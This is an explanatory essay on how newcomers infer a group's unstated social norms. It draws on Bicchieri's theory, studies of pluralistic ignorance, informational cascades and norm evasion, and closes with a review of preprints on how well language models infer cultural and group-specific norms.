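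This mistake is odd, since each person knows from their own case that conformity can be insincere. One explanation is that fear of embarrassment has few outward signs, so we notice our own and miss other people's. Another is that our culture teaches us to underestimate how much social pressure moves people. Bicchieri adds that the fear itself requires believing that others are sincere. If a man in the office thought all seven colleagues were also only pretending to approve, he would have much less reason to worry about how they would react if he left.

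In her example of women who privately dislike wearing a veil, each woman takes the others' veils as a sign of religious conviction. Suppose one of these women thinks that a stranger has a 50 per cent chance of being devout, and that devout women always wear the veil. If she assumes that a woman without conviction would wear it only a quarter of the time, seeing the stranger in a veil raises her estimate to 80 per cent. But she herself has no conviction and wears a veil every day. If she assumed that other women without conviction did the same, seeing the stranger's veil would leave her estimate at 50 per cent.

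An outsider who has read about pluralistic ignorance could make the opposite mistake and assume that every veiled woman is secretly unwilling to wear the veil. Bicchieri and Dimant note that many Muslim women wear it proudly as a sign of religious identity, while others in strict countries may wear it only because the penalties are severe. Because the clothing is the same, an observer needs other evidence to tell these cases apart.

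Bicchieri cites several surveys in which people misjudged their own group's views. In one, 78 per cent of prison guards approved of an officer speaking up for an accused inmate at a disciplinary hearing, but only 44 per cent of those guards thought that other guards would agree. In surveys of white Americans in the 1960s and 1970s, 18 per cent favoured racial segregation, while 47 per cent believed that most white people did. People who believed this would have given a sincere but badly mistaken answer if asked about public opinion.

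In the best-known study of this kind, reported in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked 132 Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of students there, and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On a scale from 1 to 11, students rated their own comfort a little above 5 on average and the average student's at about 7. If everyone had been honest and well informed, the two figures would have been the same.

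Some of the gap may come from students who understated their own comfort to sound responsible. Others may have been thinking of the loudest drinkers when they pictured the average student. But The Behavioral Scientist's *pluralistic ignorance* reports that in one of the studies, men's attitudes moved towards the supposed norm over a semester, though women's did not. That result is hard to explain as bad guessing alone.

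People's values can change to fit a mistaken expectation. Bicchieri suggests that this is most likely when people had no settled view to begin with, as when new students form a view on drinking. If enough of them come to approve of it, the belief that most students approve becomes true. An observer at the end of the year may then find sincere support for a norm that few students supported at the start of the year.

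### Two orders of beer

Pluralistic ignorance explains why people keep following a norm they dislike, but not how such a norm begins. *The Great Illusion* (1999), by Bicchieri and Fukui, rejects the idea that bad norms last because people mistake them for good ones. Its examples include countries where firms routinely bribe officials for contracts, although many of those involved dislike it. The article connects such norms with informational cascades. In a cascade, people do best to copy earlier choices whatever their own information or preferences, so their choices no longer reveal either.

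Bicchieri's chapter illustrates this with balls drawn from an urn, and the same numbers apply to students ordering drinks one at a time at the first party of term. Each student wants to drink what most students prefer. They know that 90 per cent of students prefer the same drink, but not whether it is beer or soda, so they begin by giving each a probability of 50 per cent.

| Student | Orders seen so far | Own taste | Probability that most prefer beer | Orders |
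|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Beer | 90% | Beer |
| Second | One beer | Beer | 99% | Beer |
| Third | Two beers | Soda | 90% | Beer |
| Fourth | Three beers | Soda | 90% | Beer |

The third student's taste is evidence that most people prefer soda, but the two earlier orders outweigh it. The fourth student should realise that the third would have ordered beer whatever their own taste, and should ignore that order. From then on everyone orders beer, even if 90 of the remaining 98 students prefer soda. In Bicchieri's model, the second student would have tossed a coin if they had preferred soda, because that taste would have exactly balanced the first order.

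Suppose a newcomer walks in after 20 orders of beer. Only the first two orders carried any information, so the odds that most students prefer beer should be 81 to 1. If the newcomer treats every order as independent evidence, they will put the odds at 9²⁰ to 1 and be practically certain.

In the full model, a few trendsetters instead choose first, all at once and according to their own tastes, and everyone else waits to see what they do. With two trendsetters picked at random, an unpopular drinking norm arises only if both belong to the minority. The chance of this is 1 per cent if 90 per cent of students prefer soda, and about 20 per cent if only 55 per cent do. With ten trendsetters, the chance of an unpopular norm is practically zero in the first population and 26 per cent in the second.

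These figures suggest that chance alone does not explain a norm that nearly everyone dislikes very well. However, trendsetters are rarely a random sample. If the students who arrive first at parties are unusually keen on drinking, half of them might prefer beer even though only a tenth of all students do. The chance that two of them both choose beer would then be 25 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

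In *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, Neill shows that when people choose in sequence, the majority can also end up with the option they like less. The agents in his model reason from others' choices but naively assume those choices reflect real preferences.

In Bicchieri's model, such a norm is easy to overturn because it rests on little evidence. Two people who order soda can end a norm that began with two orders of beer, provided that others believe they really like soda. She doesn't expect every disliked norm to be this fragile. Where a family must avenge an insult or lose its standing, for example, one member's refusal hurts the whole group, which gives the group an interest in punishing it.

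### People who enforce rules they dislike

People may also punish others for breaking a norm that they themselves want gone. Bicchieri takes up the economist Timur Kuran's suggestion that enforcing a norm is an easy way to look sincere. Someone who fears that others will see through their conformity can criticise a person who doesn't conform. The pressure to conform, which had been imaginary, then becomes real, because anyone who breaks the norm now meets with actual disapproval.

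Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy tested this in experiments published in 2009. In one, participants tasted wine samples from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to one sample. Participants saw ratings, apparently from other tasters, that praised the spoiled wine, and many gave similar ratings. Another taster then rated the wine honestly. Participants who had conformed judged this dissenter more harshly when the others would see their judgement than when it was private. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which people evaluated a nonsensical academic text.

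This is convincing because the conformists judged the dissenter differently in public and in private. If they had come to believe that the wine was good, they should have judged the dissenter equally harshly in both conditions. The pretence also worked, since observers in a third experiment saw people who enforced a norm as more sincere supporters of it.

The newcomer can therefore treat cold looks as good evidence that the office has a norm, but as much weaker evidence that anyone believes in it. Suppose 20 per cent of the team sincerely approve of staying late and the rest pretend to. If sincere supporters glare at 50 per cent of early departures and pretenders at 40 per cent, a glare raises the probability that the colleague who gave it is sincere only from 20 to about 24 per cent.

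People who dislike a rule can have a real interest in enforcing it, so their enforcement isn't always a pretence. Bicchieri notes that one member's refusal to fight can damage a gang's reputation for toughness and expose the others to attack. A member who hates the violence may therefore still benefit from punishing the refusal. To show false enforcement, a researcher has to rule out such an interest, which is easier in a study of wine than in a study of gangs.

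### What happens when people learn the truth

If false beliefs about others' opinions (pluralistic ignorance) sustain a norm, correcting them should weaken it. But people might also follow a bad norm when they know that everyone dislikes it, because nobody wants to be the first to change. Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2025) tested these explanations in an experiment in *'Everybody's doing it'* and found clear support for pluralistic ignorance. Uncertainty about what others preferred was crucial to whether the bad norm persisted.

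In a field study published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and brought them together in groups of about 30 from the same area. Each man said privately whether women should be free to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a reward for accuracy. Although 87 per cent agreed, the average guess was 63 per cent, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

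The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. At the end, each man could take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who hadn't heard the figure, 23 per cent chose the service, compared with 32 per cent of those who had. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. Slightly more of the informed men's wives also had such a job, but that difference could have been due to chance.

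The information changed what some men did without changing the pay or the jobs on offer, as Bicchieri's theory would predict for people with a conditional preference. The low number of working wives before then could have misled an observer into thinking that the husbands opposed women working, when most of them said they didn't. But the information changed the choice of only about 9 men in 100, many fewer than had underestimated the others' support. Some families may not have needed the service, and some men who believed women should be free to work may not have wanted their own wives to take a job.

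As in the dictator experiments, some men may instead have changed their own views of what is right when they heard the figure. Asking for their private opinions again afterwards would have helped to separate these explanations.

Corrections don't always have this much effect. In a 2025 study of 11 countries by Sandra Geiger and colleagues, people underestimated how many of their compatriots held views favourable to climate action, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and about 21 in Brazil. Telling them the true figure did very little, though it may have made them slightly more willing to express their own view.

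Bicchieri's theory suggests two reasons why a correction might fail. The behaviour may not depend on expectations, as when someone drives because there is no bus. Or the correction may supply only one of the two expectations that people need. A person who learns that most neighbours approve of flying less can still see that they all fly, and evidence from dictator games suggests that what others do often influences people more than what others approve of.

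### How common the mistakes are

Researchers have found such misperceptions on many subjects. In a 2022 review, Bursztyn and David Yang concluded that these misperceptions are widespread and that measurement error alone doesn't explain them. They also found that corrections generally make people's beliefs more accurate and sometimes change their behavior. But a review of published studies probably overstates how often people are wrong, because researchers tend to study questions where they already suspect a misperception.

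*The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why people often underestimate support for climate action and women's rights. In the model, misperceptions develop differently in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms, than in "loose" ones, which have more flexible norms. The results suggest that accurate information could help correct misperceptions in loose cultures. Geiger and colleagues found some evidence, in survey data from 55 countries, that people underestimate others' willingness to pay for climate action slightly more in looser cultures.

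A wrong guess about a percentage may not show a wrong belief about a norm. People who are unsure of a proportion tend to guess nearer the middle of the scale. In 2025, Brian Guay and colleagues argued that this largely explains why people overestimate small minorities and underestimate large majorities. The same habit could affect guesses about opinions. If the Saudi men had given their own information about a third of the weight and otherwise guessed 50 per cent, their average guess would have been close to 63 per cent, even if they had no particular prejudice about what their neighbours thought of working women. The Oregon landlords who guessed that half of other landlords would accept an unmarried couple may have had no idea how many would.

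Guessing towards the middle can't explain every mistake people make about others' opinions. Princeton students who felt slightly uncomfortable with campus drinking placed the average student past the scale's midpoint of 6, on the comfortable side. Researchers can run the same check elsewhere by asking about several opinions, some held by most people and some by few. Uncertain guessers should underestimate how many people hold the popular opinions and overestimate how many hold the rare ones. People who have misread others' conduct should err in the direction that conduct suggests, whether a majority or a minority holds the opinion.

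The figure for private opinions can be wrong too. If some of the Saudi men said what they thought a foreign researcher wanted to hear, true support was below 87 per cent and the guesses were closer to the truth than they seemed. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a list experiment in a separate online survey. In a list experiment, people report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Estimated support was about the same as when the researchers asked directly, so politeness probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

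The cause of a mistake may also affect how long a correction lasts. A man who guessed 63 per cent because he had never thought about it can learn the true figure and remember it, but a student who guessed too high because of what he sees at parties will keep seeing it. In 1998, Christine Schroeder and Prentice reported that first-year students who had discussed these misperceptions with one another were drinking less four to six months later than students who had discussed making responsible decisions. The first group had heard their classmates' doubts in person, which may be easier to remember than a percentage. Few studies follow people for longer, and a follow-up that records only behaviour can't show whether the corrected belief has lasted.

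## Conditions under which inference from context is reliable

If members of a group can misread one another, an outsider has even more ways to go wrong. Someone who concludes after a few weeks in an office that the team expects everyone to stay until the head leaves is relying on several assumptions. We can set them out as the premises of an argument:

1. The people the newcomer is watching are the ones whose conduct and opinions count here.
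2. The newcomer can see the relevant conduct, or traces of it that nothing else would leave.
3. Some people break the rule, and others react.
4. What people do and say in public is sincere, and each person provides separate evidence.
5. The newcomer has nothing to gain from one answer rather than another.
6. The norm changes more slowly than the evidence arrives.
7. If the newcomer is wrong, someone will correct the mistake, at a cost the newcomer can bear.

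If all seven hold, the team probably expects what the newcomer thinks it expects.

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri states that a rule can be a social norm in one population but not another, and that an observer can't always see the conduct a norm governs. Two of these premises rest on those facts. The other five come from her examples, her account of disliked norms, and experiments she ran with colleagues, but she doesn't present them as conditions on inference.

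A newcomer who is 90 per cent sure of each of the seven premises, and has no reason to think they are correlated, should be only about 48 per cent sure that all of them are true. If one is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the evidence supports it less.

### Whose conduct counts

Under Bicchieri's definition, a population can be a handful of people or a whole nation, so the newcomer has to decide which colleagues' leaving times to count. Suppose the accountants at the other end of the floor go home at half past five and nobody minds. A newcomer who treated the two teams as one group would see half the room leave early without consequences, and might conclude that there was no norm against leaving early even though their own team has one.

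The people who follow a norm may also differ from those who enforce it. Bicchieri mentions in a footnote that one group sometimes imposes a norm on another, whose members mostly comply out of fear or for a reward. If senior staff expect trainees to stay late but leave whenever they like, a trainee can't learn when to leave by watching them. The trainee would learn much more from seeing how senior staff react when another trainee leaves.

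People differ, too, in how much they care about a group's rules. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a 2010 model by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, in which a person's choice is a weighted average of what they would privately prefer and what their social category prescribes:

choice = (1 − w) × private preference + w × prescription

The weight, w, rises with how strongly the person is attached to the category. Suppose a colleague would like to leave at 5.30, the team's rule is 6.50, and w is 0.25. The colleague leaves at 5.50. Someone who has no attachment to the team and prefers to leave at 5.50 does the same. The newcomer can't work out the team's rule from either departure without knowing how much that person cares about the team.

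### Conduct that nobody sees

Outsiders have to judge whether people follow a norm about private conduct by the consequences, such as the number of pregnancies in Bicchieri's example of a norm against sex before marriage. Suppose one unmarried couple in a hundred has a pregnancy in a given year. About 5 couples in the hundred are breaking the norm if those who have sex take no precautions and a fifth of them conceive, but about 50 are breaking it if they take precautions and only one in fifty conceives.

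Compliance could therefore fall from 95 to 50 per cent without the neighbours noticing, provided precautions spread at the same time. This is one way a norm could outlive compliance. An observer there could correctly infer that people believe most couples abstain and that they disapprove of those who don't, and would be wrong only in concluding that most couples do abstain.

A norm can also be hard to observe because people avoid the situations where it applies. According to Colin Turnbull, the starving Ik hunted alone and furtively so they wouldn't have to share their catch with anyone they met, and mended their roofs at night to avoid offers of help. An observer looking for sharing would have found very little, but the trouble people took to avoid it was evidence of a norm.

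That evidence depends on Turnbull having understood why the Ik hunted alone and mended roofs at night. Someone might hunt alone because game was scarce, or mend a roof at night because they had spent the day looking for food. The linguist Bernd Heine, who later worked among the Ik, disputed much of Turnbull's account in 1985. In 2020, Cathryn Townsend and colleagues reported that the Ik gave about as much in dictator games as people elsewhere, and that their culture encouraged sharing with those in need. They thought Turnbull had probably seen real selfishness, but during a severe famine. Their findings support the claim that the Ik had norms of sharing, but don't confirm Turnbull's explanation of the night repairs.

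### Hidden breaches and borrowed opinions

Reactions to breaches are usually the best evidence for separating a norm from its rival explanations, but people react only to breaches they notice. *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion* (Bicchieri and Chavez, 2013) distinguishes openly flouting a norm from norm evasion, which is deliberately violating it in private. In the paper's hypothetical example, a man who wants a coveted ticket but doesn't want to queue arrives late with a cane and a fake bandage on his foot, and people let him go to the front. A tourist watching this wouldn't recognise the breach and would see nobody object. If the tourist also missed the bandage, the scene would look like evidence that people there don't care who goes first.

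Insincere signals mainly mislead people who are trying to infer what others value. A newcomer can still correctly infer what colleagues expect of one another, even under pluralistic ignorance.

Newcomers make a different error when signals aren't independent: they count the same evidence several times. Bicchieri mentions people who bought internet shares because many of their acquaintances were buying them and doing well. Eight colleagues who recommend the same shares may all be relying on the judgement of whoever bought first. Similarly, eight people who say that the head minds people leaving early may all have heard it from one person who once thought the head looked annoyed.

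### Readers with something to gain

People tend to read a norm in their own favour when it allows more than one interpretation. In a 1996 experiment by John Kagel and colleagues, which Bicchieri and Chavez describe, a proposer and a responder divided 100 chips, each worth 30 cents to the proposer and 10 cents to the responder. An equal split of the chips would give the proposer $15 and the responder $5, while an equal split of the money would give the responder 75 chips. When both sides knew the values, proposers offered slightly more than half the chips, and responders rejected about half the offers. Proposers seemed to favour an equal split of the chips, and responders an equal split of the money.

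That experiment didn't measure what the players believed. The proposers may have thought their offers fair, or known they were unfair and hoped to get away with them. To distinguish these explanations, Bicchieri and Chavez repeated their own ultimatum game with 64 participants. A proposer could split $10 equally, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin flip choose between the two. Before each game, both sides said which options they thought fair and estimated how many others agreed.

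| | Proposers | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| *Responders could see whether the proposer had used the coin* | | |
| Thought using the coin was fair | 81% | 52% |
| Average estimate of how many responders thought so | 76% | 46% |
| *Responders could not tell* | | |
| Thought using the coin was fair | 72% | 43% |
| Average estimate of how many responders thought so | 62% | 39% |

Because the researchers assigned the roles at random, the differences probably come from the roles themselves. Using the coin was better for proposers than an equal split, and they were more likely than responders to think it fair. They also overestimated how many responders agreed, by 24 percentage points when the coin was visible and 19 when it wasn't. The responders' own estimates were only 6 and 4 points too low. So the proposers misjudged what responders thought was fair, in the direction that favored proposers.

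Proposers and responders generally thought it unfair for the proposer to keep $8. Only 4 of the 32 proposers chose that option when responders could see what the proposer had done, but about half did when responders couldn't tell. Bicchieri and Chavez report that 11 of 15 proposers who kept $8 in those circumstances considered it unfair. On average, the proposers who did so estimated that only 21 per cent of responders would think it fair, so they understood the norm and evaded it. In this experiment, having a stake distorted people's reading of an option whose fairness was open to dispute, but not of one that most people agreed was unfair.

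A personal stake can also affect whether people think others are following a norm. Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2023), in *It's not a lie if you believe the norm does not apply*, studied this with people who could earn money by lying. In the experiment, described in their working paper *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It* (2019), each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result. Only reporting a five earned money. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest participants would report a five only about 17 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of a group reported a five, about 28 per cent of those who had rolled something else must have lied.

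Before rolling, some participants guessed whether most people in an earlier session had been honest, while others guessed whether most had approved of honesty. The researchers gave them a reason to guess accurately, but only some participants knew they would later have a chance to lie.

Among participants who guessed about others' conduct, those who already knew they could profit from lying were more likely to believe that lying was widespread, and they also lied more. Among participants who guessed what others approved of, knowing this beforehand changed neither their guesses nor how much they lied. A group that made no guesses lied just as much. Only participants who guessed about conduct before they knew they could profit from lying lied substantially less.

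Bicchieri and colleagues explain this by supposing that some people refrain from lying only if they believe both that most others are honest and that most others disapprove of lying. Such a person can justify a lie by giving up either belief. They can accept that most people disapprove of lying and still suppose that most people lie, so they don't need to distort their beliefs about disapproval.

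A further experiment supported this explanation. When participants learned that most people in an earlier session had been honest, they took it as a strong sign that most disapproved of lying, but when they learned that most disapproved, they were much less ready to conclude that most had been honest. This was sensible, because an honest report in the dice task could cost people money, while disapproving of lying was free. But honest reporting was informative partly because nobody could punish a liar. When people do something burdensome to escape punishment, such as wearing a veil in a strict country, their behavior is weaker evidence of what they believe.

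A newcomer who wants to know whether a team has a norm against leaving early should decide before someone offers them a ticket for a seven o'clock concert. A person who already holds the ticket can easily find reasons to think that the others don't always stay, or that Thursdays are different. Writing the judgement down beforehand won't make it correct, but will make it harder to revise for the sake of the concert.

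### Norms that change while we watch

Bicchieri describes the confusion when many American companies introduced casual Fridays. Friends of hers wore jeans to work and found that they were the only ones. The following Friday they wore suits, but by then more of their colleagues had switched to jeans. Wearing suits was reasonable given what they had seen the week before, but the dress code was already changing.

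Suppose that on four successive Fridays, one, three, five and seven people in a team of eight wear jeans. A newcomer who averages all four weeks will conclude that half the team dress casually, when nearly everyone now does. Relying only on the latest Friday would avoid that error, but the newcomer could then be misled by chance, such as two people having clients to meet that week.

How long it takes to learn a norm also depends on how often the situation arises. If twelve observations are enough, a newcomer can learn when people leave work each day in under three weeks, and what they wear on Fridays in three months. Learning the norms of the annual party by attending it would take twelve years, and half the team may have left by then.

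A norm can also change while behavior stays the same. In another of Bicchieri's examples, people in a group routinely avoid smoking before anyone disapproves of it. Later they come to agree that smoking is wrong, and the whole group then blames anyone who does it. Nobody smoked before or after, so an observer who looked only at behavior would miss the change. Someone who remembered that nobody used to mind smoking would now give a visitor bad advice.

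### Mistakes that correct themselves and mistakes that don't

Bicchieri says that foreigners can learn many prohibitions only by trial and error, which works if somebody lets them know when they make a mistake. But this corrects only some mistakes. A few cold looks will probably correct a newcomer who wrongly thinks that people may leave early. A newcomer who wrongly thinks that people have to stay will do so every evening, and no colleague will object. Newcomers who are careful to avoid offence may therefore end up believing in several norms that don't exist.

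Testing a suspected norm once can be worthwhile. Suppose a newcomer to a team thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it has a norm against leaving early, and that leaving early once will settle the matter. If a free evening is worth 1 point and 240 working evenings are left in the year, discovering that there is no norm would be worth about 240 points, so the expected gain is two-thirds of that, or 160. If the newcomer would lose 20 points through embarrassment by breaking a real norm, the expected loss is only about 7, so the test is clearly worth making. If the newcomer would lose 600 points because the head of the team might end their probation, the expected loss is 200, and the newcomer should find out some other way.

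In some places a single mistake has far worse consequences. In Bicchieri's Corsican example, people risked severe punishment for refusing to take part in revenge, so they had good reason not to test whether their neighbours still cared about the norm. Correction can also fail because people are too polite. If hosts say nothing about a visitor's mistake and never invite them again, the visitor doesn't learn what the mistake was.

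### When to ask instead

Newcomers can often ask about a norm instead of observing for weeks. Asking works best when people know the rule and have no reason to hide it, as with which side of the road to drive on or what to wear to a funeral. It can also reveal exceptions that a newcomer might not see for years.

People can describe their own decisions fairly accurately when they have learned explicit criteria for making them. Bicchieri's example is a business school graduate who can correctly list the factors she weighed in deciding whether to buy a share, because she learned the procedure in class. Similarly, people can often say what they considered in dividing something fairly, because their culture specifies what should count. In Bicchieri's view, these people are reporting rules they know, which doesn't require special access to their own mental processes. A question about criteria,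 such as "what would count as a good reason to leave early?", is therefore more promising than "why do you stay?"

People may never have considered what they would do if nobody else followed a rule, so their answers when asked may be unreflective. Bicchieri's habitual truth-teller, for example, had not considered it until he imagined a world of liars. Nisbett and Wilson tested self-awareness by asking whether a person's account of their own behaviour was more accurate than one an outsider could have given from a general description of the situation. If it is no more accurate, the newcomer gains little by asking.

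Other questions get a polite answer. Suppose the newcomer asks a colleague, "Would anyone mind if I left at six?" The colleague might say "not at all" 95 per cent of the time when there is no norm and 70 per cent of the time when there is one, so the answer would lower the newcomer's probability of a norm only from 33 to about 27 per cent. A former member of the team, with nothing to lose, might say this only 10 per cent of the time if there were a norm, so the same answer from that person would lower the probability to about 5 per cent.

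Asking a colleague what other people think can make it easier for them to be frank, since they don't have to admit to a personal opinion. Social desirability bias, which Aycinena and colleagues examined as a threat to surveys of this kind, may still affect the answers. It is often better to ask about a particular event, such as "What happened when Sam left early in March?", because the colleague can answer without endorsing the norm or having to explain it.

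Asking about a norm may itself breach it. Someone who asks whether they have to stay shows that they would rather leave. A newcomer can watch first, ask about something specific, and then check the answer against what people do. If a colleague says that nobody minds, but people glance at the head's door before packing up, the newcomer should trust the glances more.

### From what people expect to what is right

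Even a perfect inference would show only that people in the group expect something of one another, not that anyone ought to do it. Bicchieri notes that philosophers call it a fallacy to infer an "ought" from an "is", but that people readily do so when a practice is well established. They come to think the practice has some value in itself, and then feel obliged to meet the expectations that support it.

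Sometimes the expectation is part of why people ought to follow a rule. Bicchieri argues that rules of fairness have value only through their role in regulating how a society distributes goods and privileges, and that they must be widely followed to play this role. If others have waited their turn, a person who pushes in takes advantage of their restraint. But this argument holds only if the rule does something worth preserving and treats people acceptably, which a newcomer can't establish by counting how many people follow it.

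An observer can correctly infer that a community expects a practice even when the practice is wrong, as Chinese footbinding shows. Bicchieri, following Mackie, says that footbinding may have begun with a dancer in an emperor's palace, or among slave traders who wanted to restrain women. It spread to all but the lowest classes, and families that refused to do it faced ostracism. A visitor who met every condition for a reliable inference could have correctly concluded that respectable families expected it of one another. The visitor could also have inferred that parents who wanted their daughter to marry well had a practical reason to bind her feet, but neither conclusion would have justified crippling her.

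It also wouldn't help to point out that the practice was stable. Bicchieri stresses that an equilibrium need be neither good nor efficient, since it requires only that people's actions and expectations fit together. Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 points to a family and the pain and injury of footbinding cost it 6. If a family can find a good match for a daughter with unbound feet only where others have also given up the practice, the payoffs are:

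| | Other families bind | Other families don't bind |
|---|---|---|
| This family binds | 4 | 4 |
| This family doesn't bind | 0 | 10 |

When all other families bind, a family does better by binding too, although every family would be 6 points better off if they all stopped. These figures count only the family's interests. The practice would have been wrong even if it had served those interests well, because the daughters suffered the injury and had no choice.

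In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Chinese reformers formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. They knew what their neighbours expected. By joining together, they rejected the practice and made sure their daughters would have someone to marry.

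## How well language models infer unstated norms

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. When people say that such a model knows a norm, they may mean that it can recall one that people have described in writing, such as the rule against pushing into a queue, or that it can work out a group's own rule from what the members do and how they react. The newcomer to the office where nobody leaves before the head needs the second ability. Nobody has written about that office, so recall provides at best an initial guess about its rule.

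Most of the tests below come from preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Developers replace their models every few months, so a result for one model may not hold for its successors.

### Norms that people have written about

Language models are good at predicting what most people find appropriate. In the preprint *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Kimmo Eriksson and three co-authors had models predict people's average rating of behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than any participant's own ratings were. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 per cent.

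This comparison favors the models, because they predicted an average while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus would score badly, even if they knew that most people object.

Models did much worse with taarof, the Persian ritual politeness behind the taxi driver's offer of a free ride. In *We Politely Insist* (2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper, Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested five models on 450 role-play scenes. In scenes that called for taarof, native Persian speakers responded appropriately about 82 per cent of the time, heritage speakers 60 per cent and people with no Iranian background 42 per cent. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, scored between about 34 and 42 per cent, no better than the people with no Iranian background. The human figures are rough, since each group had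 only 11 people.

DeepSeek V3's score rose from about 37 to 69 per cent when the prompts were in Persian. The model had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that it didn't use when prompted in English. The preprint *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often violated cultural norms, at rates that varied with the country, the situation and the purpose of the user's request.

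Norms can also help people understand an ambiguous request. Suppose someone in a kitchen asks for "the mug" when one mug is clean and two are dirty. They probably want the clean one if they are serving coffee, and a dirty one if they are washing up. *Where Norms and References Collide*, a February 2026 conference paper by Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, tested 12 models on 9,000 scenes of this kind. The models chose the intended object about 44 per cent of the time on average, and the best model, GPT-4.1, did so about 60 per cent of the time. When the prompt also listed the relevant norms, the average rose to about 71 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 99.6 per cent.

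Abrams and colleagues conclude that models know little about implicit norms but can follow them once they are told them. Their human data cast doubt on the first conclusion. They generated their 9,000 scenes from 51 that people had judged. Across all those judgements, people picked only the object implied by the norm half the time, and picked it along with other objects another third of the time. On the same 51 scenes, eleven models scored between 39 and 69 per cent. The comparison is loose because people could tick several objects, but it doesn't suggest that the models were much worse than people at guessing what the speaker wanted. The list of norms given to the models also told them which features of the scene mattered, and people would probably have done better with it too.

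In the preprint *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write down the norms that apply to a situation, then gave these norms to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, which wrote the answer. In their example, the answer to a question about sunscreen then also includes advice on what to wear in the country in question. On 483 questions about different cultures, the share of answers that mentioned a relevant norm rose from 52 to 77 per cent.

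Most of this gain seems to come from writing the norms down, not from the special training. An untrained version of the same generator, with three examples in its prompt, brought the share to 74 per cent. When two people checked the answers to 50 of the questions, the untrained version did slightly better than the trained one, at 75 per cent against 73. Claude Opus 5.5, also without the training, brought the share to 84 per cent on the full set. However, an answer counts as a success if it contains at least one matching norm, even if other advice in it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also warn that such a system may treat a common practice as an obligation, which in Bicchieri's terms would confuse an empirical expectation with a normative one.

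A more capable model doesn't always agree better with local opinion. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, collected 3,023 personal dilemmas from a Danish radio programme in which a panel of three guests gives advice. A small model from the French company Mistral agreed with the panel more than the five other models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The guests may avoid unpopular opinions on air, so agreement with them shows that a model can match what Danes will say in public, which could differ from what they think.

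### Group chats with a hidden rule

Two preprints from the firm Humalike test whether models can infer a rule specific to one group. The first, *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, May 2026), put a model into a simulated chat with three or four other members, whose messages came from Gemini 3 Flash. These members followed a rule that the model couldn't see. For example, a group might respond to bad exam marks with dark jokes. If the model offered sympathy instead, the others would react, perhaps by rebuking or mocking it. The model could send a message, add a reaction or stay silent. Each of six models went through 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

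| Model | Backed down after a sanction | Correlation between examples seen and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

A model counted as backing down if it apologised, retracted a message or changed tone within three turns. Models backed down more often after a direct rebuke (80 per cent) than after mockery (61 per cent). This shows that they responded to displeasure, but they could have done so without identifying which rule they had broken.

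The correlations are better evidence of learning. A model that learns from the other members should break a rule less often after its first breach if it had seen more examples of the rule beforehand. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly showed this pattern, and the relationship was modest. The pattern could also arise without learning, because a model whose usual manner happens to suit a rule will first break it late, after many examples, and will rarely break it again. But that should have affected the other four models too, and their correlations were close to zero, so learning probably explains at least part of the result.

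A model's usual manner made a large difference. The models complied 99 per cent of the time when a group used first names, but only 64 per cent of the time when it used formal titles. A model can therefore appear to have inferred a rule that it would have followed anyway.

The second preprint, *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, June 2026), tried to remove this advantage by discarding chats in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview already followed the rule without seeing any examples. It kept 38 chats, each with two or three examples of a rule. In one group, people answered yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". In another, nobody apologised for an obvious mistake. The model under test read the chat and wrote a single reply to the last message, so it got no feedback.

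Each model answered under four kinds of prompt. The plain prompt just asked for its next message. The second told it to reply only to the latest message, and the third also asked it to consider the group's tone and habits. The fourth said that there might be a repeated local pattern or norm. Only this last hint made much difference, raising the average score from 33 to 46 per cent. The effect varied greatly between models:

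| Model | Plain prompt | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

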